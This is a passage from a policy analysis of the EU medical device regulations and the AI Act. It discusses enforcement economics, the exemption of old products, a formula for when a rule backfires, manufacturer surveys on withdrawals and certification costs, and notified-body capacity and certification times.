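Their argument is easiest to follow with a fixed fine. Suppose a firm that breaks a standard has a 10% chance of being caught and would then pay 300,000 euros. The expected fine is 30,000 euros, so a firm that cares only about money complies if this costs less than 30,000. Imagine 100 firms and two possible standards:

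- A moderate standard prevents four injuries at each firm that complies. Ninety firms can meet it for less than 30,000 euros, so it prevents 90 × 4 = 360 injuries.
- A strict standard prevents six injuries at each firm that complies. Only 50 firms can meet it for less than 30,000 euros, so it prevents 50 × 6 = 300 injuries.

The strict standard prevents fewer injuries because firms that can't afford to meet it do nothing, since partial compliance would not reduce their fine.

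Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, objects that the advice depends on the shape of the penalty, and that American penalties vary. If the fine is much smaller for firms that go part of the way, the 40 firms that can afford the moderate measures but not the strict ones may take the moderate measures anyway. The strict standard would then prevent 300 + 40 × 4 = 460 injuries, more than the moderate one. Garvie and Keeler (1994) add that regulators can choose how much to monitor and enforce. If they catch twice as many violators, the expected fine doubles. Viscusi (2023) now favours that kind of remedy for pollution rules, keeping standards based on costs and benefits but greatly increasing the sanctions for breaking them.

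In this example, even the strict standard prevents 300 more injuries than having no standard. A weakly enforced added rule reduces safety only if firms also abandon precautions they would otherwise have taken. This could happen if a manufacturer would have accepted an MDR assessment alone but, because of the AI Act, describes its software as class I and so avoids the notified body's review altogether.

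### Old products that stay in use

Many safety and environmental rules apply only to new products, because upgrading old equipment is often expensive and its owners bought it in good faith. But these rules raise the price of replacing old products, so people keep them longer.

The economist Howard Gruenspecht analyzed this effect for cars in 1982. If stricter emission standards make new cars more expensive, some buyers choose a used car instead. Used cars become more valuable, so owners repair vehicles they would otherwise have scrapped, and more old, dirty cars stay on the road. Gruenspecht combined estimates of how strongly drivers respond to prices and how much the 1981 American standards added to the cost of a new car.

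*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reports that the standards reduced new car sales by 2–5% over five years. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. By 1990, the standards had reduced both, as Congress intended, with carbon monoxide 4.5% below that baseline and hydrocarbons 15% below. Nitrogen oxide emissions were lower throughout.

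Later work on cars found a smaller problem. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimated that 13–16% of the fuel savings expected from efficiency standards are lost because people keep used cars longer. The evidence on American power plants is also mixed. One study that Stavins reviews concluded that regulation delayed the retirement of old plants, which harmed the environment. Another found that regulation had increased the age of plants by more than 22%, but for the most part found no significant effect of age on emissions.

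The power plant rules also discouraged improvements. An old plant was exempt unless its owner made a major modification that increased emissions, and the line between maintenance and modification was unclear. An efficiency upgrade could end the exemption by leading the owner to run the plant more, even if the upgrade cut pollution across the region. If AI software is exempt until its design changes significantly, its maker faces a similar choice between making a major improvement and keeping the exemption.

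According to Stavins, such rules do the most harm when products last a long time, newer versions are much cleaner and old ones get worse with age. AI software improves quickly, so a hospital that keeps an old version may miss large improvements. Software doesn't wear out, but its accuracy can fall if the hospital buys new scanners or starts to see different patients. It is much easier to replace than a power station, which should limit the harm.

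Firms with products already on sale may benefit from such an exemption because it makes entry more expensive for competitors. Stavins gives this as one reason trade associations have supported strict standards for newcomers.

### How bad the substitute has to be

When a product disappears, the effect on safety depends on what people use instead. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected cases in which attempts to reduce one risk created another, such as bans on dangerous chemicals that led to riskier substitutes. Esty's review of the book, titled *What's the Risk in Risk?*, describes why environmentalists have been wary of this way of thinking. In their view, putting risk analysis at the centre of regulators' work hampers protection. Regulators would misjudge a rule if they counted every new risk it creates but overlooked the other risks it happens to reduce.

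The comparison can be put in a formula. Let h₀ be the average harm without the rule, for instance the number of serious injuries and late diagnoses per 1,000 patients. With the rule, a share w of patients lose their product because its maker withdraws it, and the average harm from whatever they use instead is hₛ. For the other patients, average harm is h₁. The rule backfires if

(1 − w)h₁ + w·hₛ > h₀,

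which can be rearranged as

hₛ > (h₀ − (1 − w)h₁) / w.

Suppose the rule reduces harm from 10 to 8 among patients whose products stay on sale, and that 10% of patients lose theirs. The limit is then

(10 − 0.9 × 8) / 0.1 = 28.

The substitute would have to be 2.8 times as harmful as the average product was without the rule. The table shows how this limit changes with the share of patients affected and how much the rule improves the remaining products. Harm without the rule is 10 throughout.

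| Harm from products still on sale (h₁) | 5% of patients lose theirs | 10% lose theirs | 30% lose theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (large improvement) | 48 | 28 | 14.7 |
| 9 (moderate improvement) | 29 | 19 | 12.3 |
| 9.9 (almost none) | 11.9 | 10.9 | 10.2 |

The bottom row shows why the overlap between the MDR and the AI Act matters. If the AI Act mostly repeats what notified bodies already ask for, the limit stays close to 10, and a slightly worse substitute is enough to make the rule reduce safety. A redundant rule can therefore do harm unless it is cheap enough to comply with that nobody withdraws a product because of it.

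The share w is a share of patients, not products. Fixed costs mainly drive out products with few buyers, so the 10% of products withdrawn might serve only 1% of patients. With h₁ at 8, the limit would then be 208. A survey finding that firms plan to drop a tenth of their devices is therefore of little use for estimating total harm unless it also covers how many people use those devices.

The harm from the substitute, hₛ, is also an average. Suppose three-quarters of the patients who lose their software get a competitor's product, with a harm of 8, and the rest get nothing, with a harm of 60. The average is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 60 = 21. This is below the limit of 28, so the rule reduces total harm, but a small group of patients suffers six times as much harm as before. Patients with rare diseases could easily be in that group.

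Some substitutes are also outside the regulator's control. Mulligan argues that studies of drug approval miss some of its harm because patients waiting for a new medicine turn to untested remedies that the FDA doesn't control. Similarly, if a hospital lost its X-ray software, a radiologist might be tempted to show images to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody had tested for reading X-rays.

To allow for old products, let u be the share of patients whose software stays on sale unchanged, with an average harm of hᵤ. The condition becomes

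hₛ > (h₀ − (1 − w − u)h₁ − u·hᵤ) / w.

Suppose 40% of patients have such software, 10% lose theirs and the remaining 50% benefit from the rule as before. If the old software is as harmful as it would have been without the rule, hᵤ is 10 and the limit falls from 28 to 20, because the rule benefits fewer patients. But if the manufacturer would have improved the software without the rule, hᵤ is higher than h₀. The limit falls to 16 if hᵤ is 11, and to 10 if hᵤ is 12.5.

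Old products can even make a rule backfire when nobody withdraws anything. If 40% of patients have unchanged software and the other 60% see harm fall from 10 to 8, total harm rises once

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × hᵤ > 10,

that is, once hᵤ exceeds 13. This is what Gruenspecht found for carbon monoxide in the early years of the car standards.

### When a second layer helps

A second rule can prevent harm only if it leads someone to find or fix a hazard that the first one misses. Suppose 100 devices have a dangerous fault and an MDR assessment detects 80 of them. If the AI requirements reveal half of the other 20, ten faulty devices reach patients instead of 20. If they reveal only faults that the MDR assessment would have found, 20 still reach patients and the extra money is wasted. Since the same notified body normally carries out both checks, any benefit must come from new questions, data or expertise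 rather than from a second, independent reviewer.

Shared paperwork lowers the cost of the second layer and so reduces withdrawals. In the licence example, if combining the documents halved the five-year cost of the AI layer from 110,000 to 55,000 euros, the total would fall to 305,000 euros and the threshold would fall from 144 licences to 122.

Assessors also need enough time. Patients go without a product for a year whether it is waiting for a certificate or has been withdrawn, and hurried assessors may miss faults under both laws. Mendeloff described a related problem with toxic substances in American workplaces in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*. Very strict standards can leave other hazards without any standard, and five standards that each halve exposure may do more good than one that cuts it by 95%. In 1990 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein listed this effect and the problem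 of rules that bind only new products among the "paradoxes of the regulatory state". He saw these as reasons to design regulation better rather than abandon it.

Buzbee, a law professor, argues that when many regulators could deal with a problem, each has an incentive to leave it alone. A device authority might leave bias in X-ray software to the AI authority, and the AI authority might consider it a medical matter. Overlapping laws work better if it is clear which authority has to act.

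Finally, the effect on safety depends on which products are withdrawn. Suppose the withdrawn products caused a harm of 30 while the average across all products was 10. If they served 10% of patients, the average for everyone else was (10 − 0.1 × 30) / 0.9, or about 7.8. Even if the rule improved none of the remaining products, it would reduce total harm as long as the substitutes caused harm below 30. A requirement for good clinical evidence is more likely than a fixed fee to remove the more harmful products.

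## What manufacturers report: withdrawals, costs and small firms

In surveys, most device makers that explained why they stopped selling a product in the EU blamed the cost of getting it approved again, and almost none mentioned safety. This fits the fixed-cost mechanism, in which products with few buyers are withdrawn first. But makers would benefit from lighter rules, and most did not answer the surveys.

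### The Commission's three surveys

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of medical device availability that the European Commission funded from the EU's health budget. The Austrian National Public Health Institute led the study with two consultancies. They surveyed manufacturers three times and reported the answers in *Study supporting the monitoring of availability of medical devices* (2024) and similarly titled reports in 2025 and 2026. Industry representatives commented on drafts of the later questionnaires. The Commission, national authorities and trade associations distributed the survey link, and any manufacturer could reply.

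| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | October 2023 | October 2024 | October 2025 |
| Replies analysed | 658 | 254 | 213 |
| Makers of medical devices | 501 | 161 | 152 |
| Of these, had stopped supplying some devices | 161 (32%) | 78 (48%) | 73 (48%) |
| Makers of in vitro diagnostics | 130 | 60 | 49 |
| Of these, had stopped supplying some tests | 55 (42%) | 24 (40%) | 30 (61%) |

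The replies also include firms that represent foreign manufacturers in the EU and, in the second survey, importers and distributors. The first survey's figures are preliminary.

The rise from 32% to 48% among device makers is weak evidence of a trend, because the mix of firms answering changed each time. In the third survey, only 57% of respondents said they had taken part before. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) promised in its questionnaire only that the results would be comparable "to some extent". In the first survey, a further 14% of device makers had not stopped supplying anything but planned to, so 46% had either stopped or planned to. The later 48% may mean that firms carried out their plans, but the published results don't follow individual firms from one survey to the next.

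Nobody can calculate a response rate, because the institute doesn't know how many firms received the link. In late 2023, notified bodies counted 13,398 clients for medical devices. The 501 device makers in the first survey equal less than 4% of that number, and the 152 in the third about 1%. If those 152 were a random sample, the true share that had stopped supplying something would probably lie between 40% and 56%. But firms that have struggled with the MDR have more reason than other firms to work through 59 questions, and some of the associations that shared the link were campaigning to change the law. Some bias may also run the other way, since a small firm overwhelmed by the MDR may have no time for a questionnaire.

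The percentages also count firms rather than products, so a maker that dropped one product counts the same as one that dropped all of its products. The makers in the third survey had about 134,000 devices from the old directives on the market, or almost 900 each on average, counting every catalogue number separately. The results don't include the total number of products dropped or an estimate of how many patients used them, so they aren't enough to calculate the share w in the backfire formula.

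Firms also drop products when no law has changed, and the surveys have no figure for how often they did so before the MDR. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of dropping any given product for ordinary commercial reasons. Over five years, the chance that it drops at least one is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

if it sells 10 products, and

1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 92%

if it sells 50. So even very slow normal turnover could produce a figure like 48%. What the surveys add is the reasons, which give some idea of how many of the withdrawals were due to the MDR.

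### Why device makers dropped products

The institute asked manufacturers that had stopped supplying a product to give their main reasons, and allowed more than one. The table omits a few less common answers, such as shortages of materials.

| Main reason | Devices, 2nd survey (78 makers) | Devices, 3rd survey (73 makers) | Diagnostics, 2nd survey (24 makers) | Diagnostics, 3rd survey (30 makers) |
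|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue does not justify the cost of re-approval | 61 | 46 | 15 | 0 |
| Low sales | 31 | 37 | 14 | 19 |
| Low profitability | 19 | 19 | 6 | 4 |
| Newer product replaces it | 19 | 16 | 12 | 17 |
| End of the product's life cycle | 18 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalls or safety concerns | 1 | 1 | not listed | 0 |

In the third survey, 46 of the 73 device makers (63%) named the cost of re-approval, down from 78% a year earlier. Half named low sales. These two answers probably often describe the same problem, because a product that sells poorly is the least likely to earn back a fixed cost. But firms would have dropped poor sellers eventually. The MDR made firms decide about their whole range within a few years, so it may have brought some withdrawals forward.

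In the second survey, 51 of 161 device makers said the longer transition periods had affected which products they moved to the MDR. The transition is still under way, so some withdrawals may not have happened yet.

Only one maker in each survey named recalls or safety concerns, but this does not show that the other withdrawn products were safe or that patients were worse off without them. A firm has little reason to tell a government survey that its product was unsafe, and the "cost of re-approval" can include the cost of finding out whether it was. In the third survey, one maker said it lacked clinical data for every combination of use, patient group and operation for its devices, and considered the necessary studies too expensive relative to the revenue from products such as absorbable screws and plates for mending bones. Without those data, nobody can tell whether withdrawing the products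 harmed or protected patients.

Five of the 73 makers said their withdrawals affected orphan or niche devices, compared with 9 of 78 a year earlier. An orphan device is for a condition that affects no more than 12,000 people a year in the EU, and it must either fill a gap in the available options or offer a benefit over them. Even a few such withdrawals could do serious harm, because these patients are the least likely to find a substitute.

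The surveys provide almost no information about AI. The product category that manufacturers named most often, with 23 mentions in the third survey, combines software with medical equipment, accessories and consumables.

### Diagnostics makers gave different reasons

Of 49 makers of in vitro diagnostics, 30 (61%) had stopped supplying some tests since 2022, and 22 planned to stop supplying some in the coming months. Among device makers, 48% had already stopped supplying some products, though with only 49 diagnostics firms the difference could be partly chance. The IVDR was also a bigger change for many firms than the MDR. Of the 6,728 older tests these makers had on the market, 2,790 were due to move to the IVDR and would need a notified body for the first time.

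In the third survey, the reasons makers most often gave for withdrawing products were low sales (19 of 30 makers) and replacement by an updated or new product (17). None named the cost of re-approval. On its face, this suggests that most of the withdrawals were ordinary commercial decisions. Patients may be better off when a maker replaces an old test with a better one.

But the zero is hard to believe. A year earlier, 15 of 24 diagnostics makers had named re-approval costs, and so had 18 of the 22 that were planning withdrawals. A fall to zero in one year, under the same law, more likely reflects a change in the answer options or an error in the chart than a change in firms' motives. The two charts also list slightly different reasons. The safest reading is that low sales and replacement matter a great deal for diagnostics, but the third survey can't show how much re-approval costs matter.

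The 60 diagnostics makers in the second survey had 9,662 tests that needed certification under the IVDR. They planned to move 7,265 of them to the IVDR and had no such plan for the other 2,397, about 25%. These are counts of catalogue numbers, so some of the 2,397 may be old versions or different pack sizes of tests that remain on sale. In the third survey, no diagnostics maker said that tests it had already stopped supplying were orphan or niche products, though two said so of tests they planned to drop.

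### What certification costs

A quality management certificate covers a firm's procedures and the devices it makes under them. For the riskiest devices, including those in class III, the firm also needs a product certificate, which covers the technical file of a particular device. The table shows what manufacturers reported in the third survey, in euros, with means rounded to the nearest thousand.

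| Cost | Makers answering | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR quality management certificate, first issue | 52 | 89,000 | 50,000 |
| The same, yearly maintenance | 54 | 41,000 | 30,000 |
| MDR product certificate, first issue | 46 | 195,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, yearly maintenance | 43 | 46,000 | 30,000 |
| Clinical evaluation of one class IIa device | 37 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| Clinical evaluation of one class III device | 19 | 77,000 | 50,000 |
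| IVDR quality management certificate, first issue | 17 | 73,000 | 60,000 |
| IVDR product certificate, first issue | 15 | 50,000 | 48,500 |

A few very expensive cases pull the mean above the median. For MDR product certificates, answers ranged from 15,000 to 1.3 million euros. The median costs of a certificate happen to match those in the example of the 500-euro licence, where the firm had to sell 100 licences a year to cover them. A firm that pays the mean costs spends about 426,000 euros over five years and has to sell about 170 licences a year. The median is the better guide to a typical manufacturer's costs, and the mean is better for estimating the burden on the whole industry.

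The first survey shows how badly a mean can mislead. It asked only about notified bodies' fees, and the mean for a product certificate was 539,859 euros against a median of 54,000. One of the 235 makers had entered 100 million euros. Without that answer, the mean would be

(235 × 539,859 − 100,000,000) / 234 ≈ 115,000 euros.

The lowest answer was 17 euros, so some makers evidently misread the question or mistyped. In the third survey the institute excluded the most extreme answers, and the mean fee was about 84,000 euros, about 85% below the earlier mean. This doesn't show that fees fell that much, because the median only fell from 54,000 to 50,000 euros. The median for quality management certificates rose from 32,000 to 32,500 euros.

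Notified-body fees make up about half the total cost of a product certificate at the median. The rest is mostly the manufacturer's own work and outside help, which cheaper or faster notified bodies would reduce only indirectly. It is unclear whether manufacturers included the cost of clinical evaluations in these totals, since the institute asked about those separately.

The figures come from firms that obtained certificates. They leave out makers that dropped a product because the quote was too high, so they may understate the costs that lead makers to withdraw products. But the institute also excluded answers of zero, because it had told makers to enter zero if they had no information, and it warned that excluding them could make the averages too high.

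MDR certificates last five years, so makers also have to pay to renew them. In the second survey, firms that had already renewed a quality management certificate reported a median cost of 20,000 euros, while firms that had not renewed one expected a median cost of 100,000 euros. For product certificates, the median was 35,000 euros for actual costs and 100,000 euros for expected costs. Firms may therefore be dropping products because they overestimate future costs. But only seven firms reported actual costs for quality management certificates and only five for product certificates, and these firms may have had simple products. In the third survey, the median cost of renewing a quality management certificate was 65,500 euros, based on ten firms.

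Uncertainty about certification costs can itself be a problem. MedTech Europe's *Public consultation* (2025), a submission to the Commission from the industry's main European association, cites the association's own 2024 survey, in which about half of manufacturers had little idea what certification would cost them the following year. The association also complains that notified bodies apply Rule 11 differently, so one may put the same software in class IIa and another in class IIb. A large company can absorb an unexpected cost of 50,000 euros more easily than a firm with ten employees and one product.

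### What the industry's own surveys add

Trade associations have also run surveys, some with more respondents. MedTech Europe conducted the survey behind its *Analysing the availability of medical devices in 2022* (2022) in April 2022, and 475 companies answered, 373 of them SMEs. An MDCG task force had commissioned the survey, according to *European survey confirms worrying development* (2022), a notice from the German industry site Weltzentrum der Medizintechnik. Medical Plastics News' *MedTech Europe survey shows MDR potentially hampering innovation* instead attributes the survey to the task force.

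MedTech Europe estimated that the respondents accounted for 60–70% of the market's revenue, much better coverage than a self-selected 1% of firms. A year after the MDR took effect, more than 85% of the over 500,000 products certified under the old directives still had no MDR certificate. Those products could stay on sale during the transition, so the figure shows a backlog rather than withdrawals.

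Also in 2022, the association of German chambers of commerce (DIHK), the Tuttlingen-based company MedicalMountains and the industry association SPECTARIS surveyed 378 manufacturers. According to Weltzentrum der Medizintechnik's notice *MDR*, they concluded that products were already disappearing because of the MDR and that many more would be gone by 2024, some of them without an alternative. The EU extended the deadlines in 2023, so nobody can tell whether the extension prevented these losses or the forecast was too pessimistic.

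A newer survey comes from four German organisations, which ran and published it themselves. BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH's *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (2025) covers 245 manufacturers, 209 of them based in Germany. The organisations state openly that they wanted evidence to support revising the law. Their main results were:

- 53% of respondents had cut research and development projects in the previous five years because of the MDR or IVDR, and almost half of these had cut them by more than 75%;
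- 40% no longer launched innovations in the EU because of the two laws;
- 34% of those with factories in the EU planned to move some or all production elsewhere, while 62% planned to stay;
- 14 of the 22 that made or had made orphan devices had dropped some because of the two laws.

The first result suggests a collapse in research, but only 20% of respondents had reduced their research staff. Some firms may have kept their engineers and moved them to regulatory paperwork, which would fit several firms' comments about their patents. Others may have exaggerated the cuts to their research. The questions also present the MDR and IVDR as the cause of the decline, which makes it easy to blame the law for a project that failed for several reasons.

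The orphan device figure measures something different from the Commission's 5 out of 73, which looks much better. The German organisations asked makers of orphan devices whether they had dropped any, while the Austrian institute asked firms that had dropped products whether these included orphan devices. Both results can be right if few firms make orphan devices and most of those firms have dropped some. However, the German result covers only 22 firms, so a few more replies from satisfied makers would have changed it considerably.

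The German organisations conclude that the MDR and IVDR have clearly failed to achieve their goals on safety, transparency and innovation. This goes further than their reported results, which cover research, launches, patents, factories, supply chains and orphan devices but do not measure whether devices became safer. MedTech Europe, by contrast, accepts in its submission that the MDR provides a good basis for device safety and performance, while criticising its complexity and cost.

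### Have small firms left the market?

Critics often warn that the MDR is driving small firms out of the market. Leaving the market can mean dropping one product, launching new ones in the United States first, selling the firm to a competitor or closing down. These outcomes affect patients very differently, and the surveys cover some of them much better than others.

Dropping a product is the best-documented response, and the 73 makers in the third survey all dropped at least one. The published results don't divide these makers by size, so they can't show whether small firms withdrew more than large ones. About 76% of all respondents had fewer than 250 employees, compared with about 90% of European medical technology companies, so large firms were overrepresented. A large company with a long catalogue is also more likely to have dropped at least one item. There is little academic evidence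 on firm size. *Impact of the new European medical device regulation* compares two surveys of orthopaedic aid makers, one taken just before the MDR applied and the other almost two years later. It found that firms of every size had difficulties with the regulation.

In the German survey, more than half of the firms that no longer launched innovations in the EU launched them elsewhere instead, most often in the United States. Firms that did so made up more than a fifth of all respondents. European patients wait longer for these products or never get them, though some products may arrive later with more evidence. The figure doesn't separate firms that postponed a European launch from firms that gave it up. Some might also have chosen the United States under any European law because its market is large. In the third Commission survey, one manufacturer wrote that it had stopped selling a small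 volume of devices in the EU to concentrate on the American market.

A manufacturer that moves its factory outside Europe can still certify its devices under the MDR and supply them to German hospitals. The manufacturers that planned to relocate also blamed energy prices, wages and a lack of skilled workers, so the 34% cannot all be attributed to device law.

Patients can still get the same product after its maker sells it. In the second Commission survey, one maker that reported discontinuing a device said it had sold the device to another company. That maker is counted among the 78 with withdrawals, even though the buyer may still be supplying the device. None of the surveys gives the number of whole firms that were sold. If a larger competitor buys a start-up because it can spread the cost of certification across more products, Europe has one fewer independent firm, but patients may keep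 the product unless the buyer wanted only the start-up's patents or customers.

The surveys can't measure closures, because a firm that has closed can't fill in a questionnaire. Suppose 10 out of 100 makers close because of the MDR, and 43 of the remaining 90 drop some products. A survey of those 90 would find that 43 / 90 = 48% had stopped supplying something, but the true figure is 53% when the closed firms, which the law hit hardest, are included. The closest case to a closure in the third survey is a diagnostics maker that planned to give up diagnostics altogether. Three others had no agreement with a notified body because they did not intend to move to the IVDR, which may end their diagnostics business but not the company.

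Business registers and insolvency records could fill this gap, but none of these surveys uses them. A researcher could take the firms that held certificates under the old directives in 2017 and check which had closed, merged or been bought by 2026. Closures alone would prove little, because small firms close every year, and the pandemic and high energy prices came during the same period. The researcher would have to compare these firms with similar ones that the MDR barely affected, such as makers of laboratory equipment that isn't a medical device. If both groups closed at about the same rate, the MDR would probably not be the main cause, even if many device makers blamed it.

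## What certification records show about notified-body shortages

Far too few notified bodies were ready when the MDR took effect in 2021. By the end of 2025, 48 of the 52 MDR bodies were taking new clients, yet manufacturers were still waiting well over a year for certificates. A lack of inspectors therefore explains the early delays much better than the recent ones.

Most of the figures come from surveys of notified bodies by the team that also surveyed manufacturers for the Commission. The Austrian National Public Health Institute lists twenty rounds between April 2023 and March 2026, and all the notified bodies replied in eighteen of them. These surveys therefore avoid the self-selection that weakens the manufacturers' answers. But the bodies report on their own performance, and several have changed how they count.

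### From 18 bodies to 52

The MDR required bodies designated under the old directives to apply for a new designation, even if they had certified pacemakers for twenty years. Applications opened in November 2017, but only 18 bodies had an MDR designation in 2020, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), a set of slides from the European association of notified bodies.

| Year | Bodies for the MDR | Bodies for the IVDR | MDR applications so far | MDR certificates so far |
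|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 6 | 3,920 | 502 |
| 2022 | 36 | 7 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| 2023 | 42 | 12 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| 2024 | 50 | 13 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| 2025 | 52 | 19 | 33,107 | 17,507 |

The numbers of notified bodies come from Team-NB. The application and certificate figures are the institute's running totals for September 2021 and for October of each later year. The Commission's December 2025 proposal gives 51 bodies for the MDR, one fewer than Team-NB's count, and 19 for the IVDR.

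Designation was slow because several authorities had to examine each applicant. Under Article 39 of the MDR, the national authority reviews the application first. A team of experts from the Commission and other member states then studies the documents and inspects the body on site. The body must correct any faults, and the MDCG makes a recommendation before the member state decides. These checks were a response to weak oversight of notified bodies before the reform. However, the Commission now calls the process fragmented and lengthy, and accepts that it reduces capacity.

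The number of bodies is also a crude measure of capacity. Of the 41 bodies in Team-NB's survey, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each by the end of 2025, while the median body had issued 68.

The early shortage was severe. At the end of April 2022, notified bodies reported 25,034 valid certificates under the old directives, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, and they had issued 1,069 under the MDR. The old certificates were due to expire by May 2024 at the latest, 25 months later. To replace them all in time, the bodies would have had to issue

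(25,034 − 1,069) / 25 ≈ 960 certificates a month.

Over the previous seven months, notified bodies had averaged about 80 certificates a month. They did not need to replace every certificate, since manufacturers planned to drop some products, but they were issuing them at a twelfth of the required rate.

Manufacturers were also behind. They had filed only 6,188 applications, so about three-quarters of the old certificates would have had no replacement even if notified bodies had approved every application. Some manufacturers had not applied because they could not find a body to take them, so it is hard to separate manufacturers' delays from the shortage of notified bodies.

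### Four extensions, and the firms that had prepared early

The EU postponed the deadlines four times.

| Adopted | What changed | New date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Start of the MDR | 26 May 2021 instead of 26 May 2020 |
| January 2022 | End of the IVDR transition | 2025 to 2027, depending on risk class |
| March 2023 | End of the MDR transition | End of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk class |
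| June 2024 | End of the IVDR transition, again | End of 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on risk class |

The first extension was a response to the pandemic. The European Commission attributes the later ones to a risk of shortages, caused by limited capacity at notified bodies, poor preparation by manufacturers and strict requirements that also covered existing devices. It describes the repeated extensions as a short-term fix that left the structural problems in place.

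The published survey results don't separate firms that prepared early from the rest, so we have to infer from the dates how the extensions affected them. The 2020 extension came a month before the MDR was due to start. Firms that were ready had paid for new procedures a year sooner than necessary, and their competitors gained another year to renew certificates under the old directives. The 2022 extension probably hurt few firms in this way, because notified bodies had issued only 31 IVDR certificates by September 2021. By the second IVDR extension, in June 2024, they had issued 940, so more test makers had already paid for certification.

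The 2023 extension affected the most firms. Notified bodies had issued 2,951 MDR certificates by that March. Suppose one maker of X-ray software obtained its certificate in mid-2021, while a competitor with an older product waits until the end of 2028. At the invented prices used earlier (100,000 euros at the start and 30,000 a year), the early firm will have paid

100,000 + 7.5 × 30,000 = 325,000 euros

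by the time the competitor has paid its first 100,000. This ignores what the competitor spends on keeping its old certificate. The early firm also has to renew its five-year certificate in 2026, before the competitor needs an MDR certificate at all. If the Commission's proposal to abolish the five-year limit becomes law, the competitor may never have to pay for a renewal. The early firm does gain more freedom to redesign its software, since a legacy device loses its exemption if its design changes significantly.

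To benefit from the 2023 extension, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a written agreement by 26 September. These intermediate deadlines prompted manufacturers to act. They filed 5,563 applications between February and June 2024, compared with 2,578 in the previous four months and 2,050 in the next four. Many firms could evidently have applied earlier but saw no reason to hurry.

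### Why 15,600 applications are not a backlog

By October 2025, manufacturers had filed 33,107 MDR applications and notified bodies had issued 17,507 certificates. The difference of 15,600 is not the number of devices waiting for approval.

According to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, the totals include 7,367 applications to change something already certified, as well as applications that notified bodies refused or manufacturers withdrew. They are also summed across the MDR's annexes, so one application can count more than once. For example, the maker of a class III implant applies under one chapter of Annex IX for its quality management system and under another for its technical file.

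Certificates don't correspond one-to-one with applications or devices, because one application can lead to several certificates and one certificate can cover many devices. In the third manufacturer survey, 772 certificates covered 49,671 catalogue numbers, an average of about 64 each.

A rough estimate of the open files starts by removing the changes and the 918 refusals:

33,107 − 7,367 − 918 = 24,822 initial applications.

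Subtracting the 10,562 first-time certificates from the number of initial applications leaves about 14,300 open files. Subtracting all 17,507 certificates would leave about 7,300, but many of those are new versions of old certificates, issued after a change, for instance. Both results include withdrawn applications and double counts, so the true number may be lower.

Whether notified bodies can finish in time depends heavily on which estimate is more accurate. They issued 7,010 certificates in the year to October 2025, about 4,200 of them first-time certificates. At that pace, they would need about one year to finish if the smaller estimate is right and more than three if the larger one is. In October 2025, the last MDR deadline was just over three years away.

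Even these ranges may be too precise. Notified bodies reported that about 22% of the applications they counted were for changes, while manufacturers in the third survey reported 59% of theirs. The institute warns that the two groups may define an application differently. By February 2026 the running total had fallen to 32,898, although a running total should never fall. The institute attributes the drop to a few bodies changing their counting methods.

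Manufacturers filed about 10,200 applications with notified bodies in the year to October 2024 and only 5,100 in the following year, while the number of certificates issued rose from about 4,900 to 7,000. The bodies were therefore working through old applications faster than before.

By contrast, Team-NB (2026), in a press release about its survey, reports that certification also slowed. Its members issued about 4,800 MDR certificates in 2024 and 4,300 in 2025. The survey covers fewer notified bodies and counts by calendar year, which may explain the difference. In the trade press report *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, Eglovitch (2026) stresses that the total for both regulations grew by only 45% after doubling in each of the two previous years. But the percentage falls whenever a total grows by the same number of certificates each year.

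Some of the drop in applications was bound to follow the rush before May 2024. Team-NB also says that manufacturers have suspended applications, and expects this to continue until the EU votes on the revision of the MDR. Eglovitch cites a study by the consultancy EY that found more than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges. The application totals don't separate firms that are waiting for easier rules, and may still apply, from firms that have dropped a product and won't.

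### How long certification takes

The Austrian National Public Health Institute asked notified bodies and manufacturers how long it takes on average to get from a signed agreement to a certificate. The table shows their answers for October 2025, as percentages of respondents in each group.

| Average time | Quality management certificate: bodies | Quality management certificate: makers | Quality management and product certificates: bodies | Quality management and product certificates: makers |
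|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 6–12 months | 33 | 23 | 11 | 18 |
| 13–18 months | 59 | 25 | 53 | 21 |
| 19–24 months | 4 | 20 | 28 | 21 |
| Over 24 months | 2 | 25 | 8 | 33 |

Most notified bodies (53%) said a quality management and product certificate takes 13 to 18 months to get, while most manufacturers (54%) said it takes 19 months or more. They disagreed about as much a year earlier, when 56% of notified bodies gave the shorter range and 58% of manufacturers gave the longer one, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL.

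Both groups could be answering honestly. Suppose a body handles ten files, eight taking 14 months and two taking 34. Its average is 18 months, so it ticks "13–18 months", while two of its clients tick "over 24". Each body's answer also counts once, whether it has handled ten files or a thousand. Self-selection among the makers probably widens the gap.

Many notified bodies may also be guessing how long certification takes. In December 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that only 17 of 53 had a monitoring system that could supply this data. A sample of certification files with dates would settle much of the dispute.

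Assessment time in this question starts when the maker and the notified body sign an agreement. Notified bodies said that 64% of files reached that point within two months of the application, but 42% of makers said it took more than three months, and 24% said more than six. Preparing the application beforehand most often takes the maker 6 to 12 months. Adding one to three months for the agreement and 13 to 18 for the assessment gives a total of 20 to 33 months, even with the notified bodies' own estimate of assessment time. A start-up with one product has to survive that long without any EU revenue from it.

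### Can manufacturers find a notified body?

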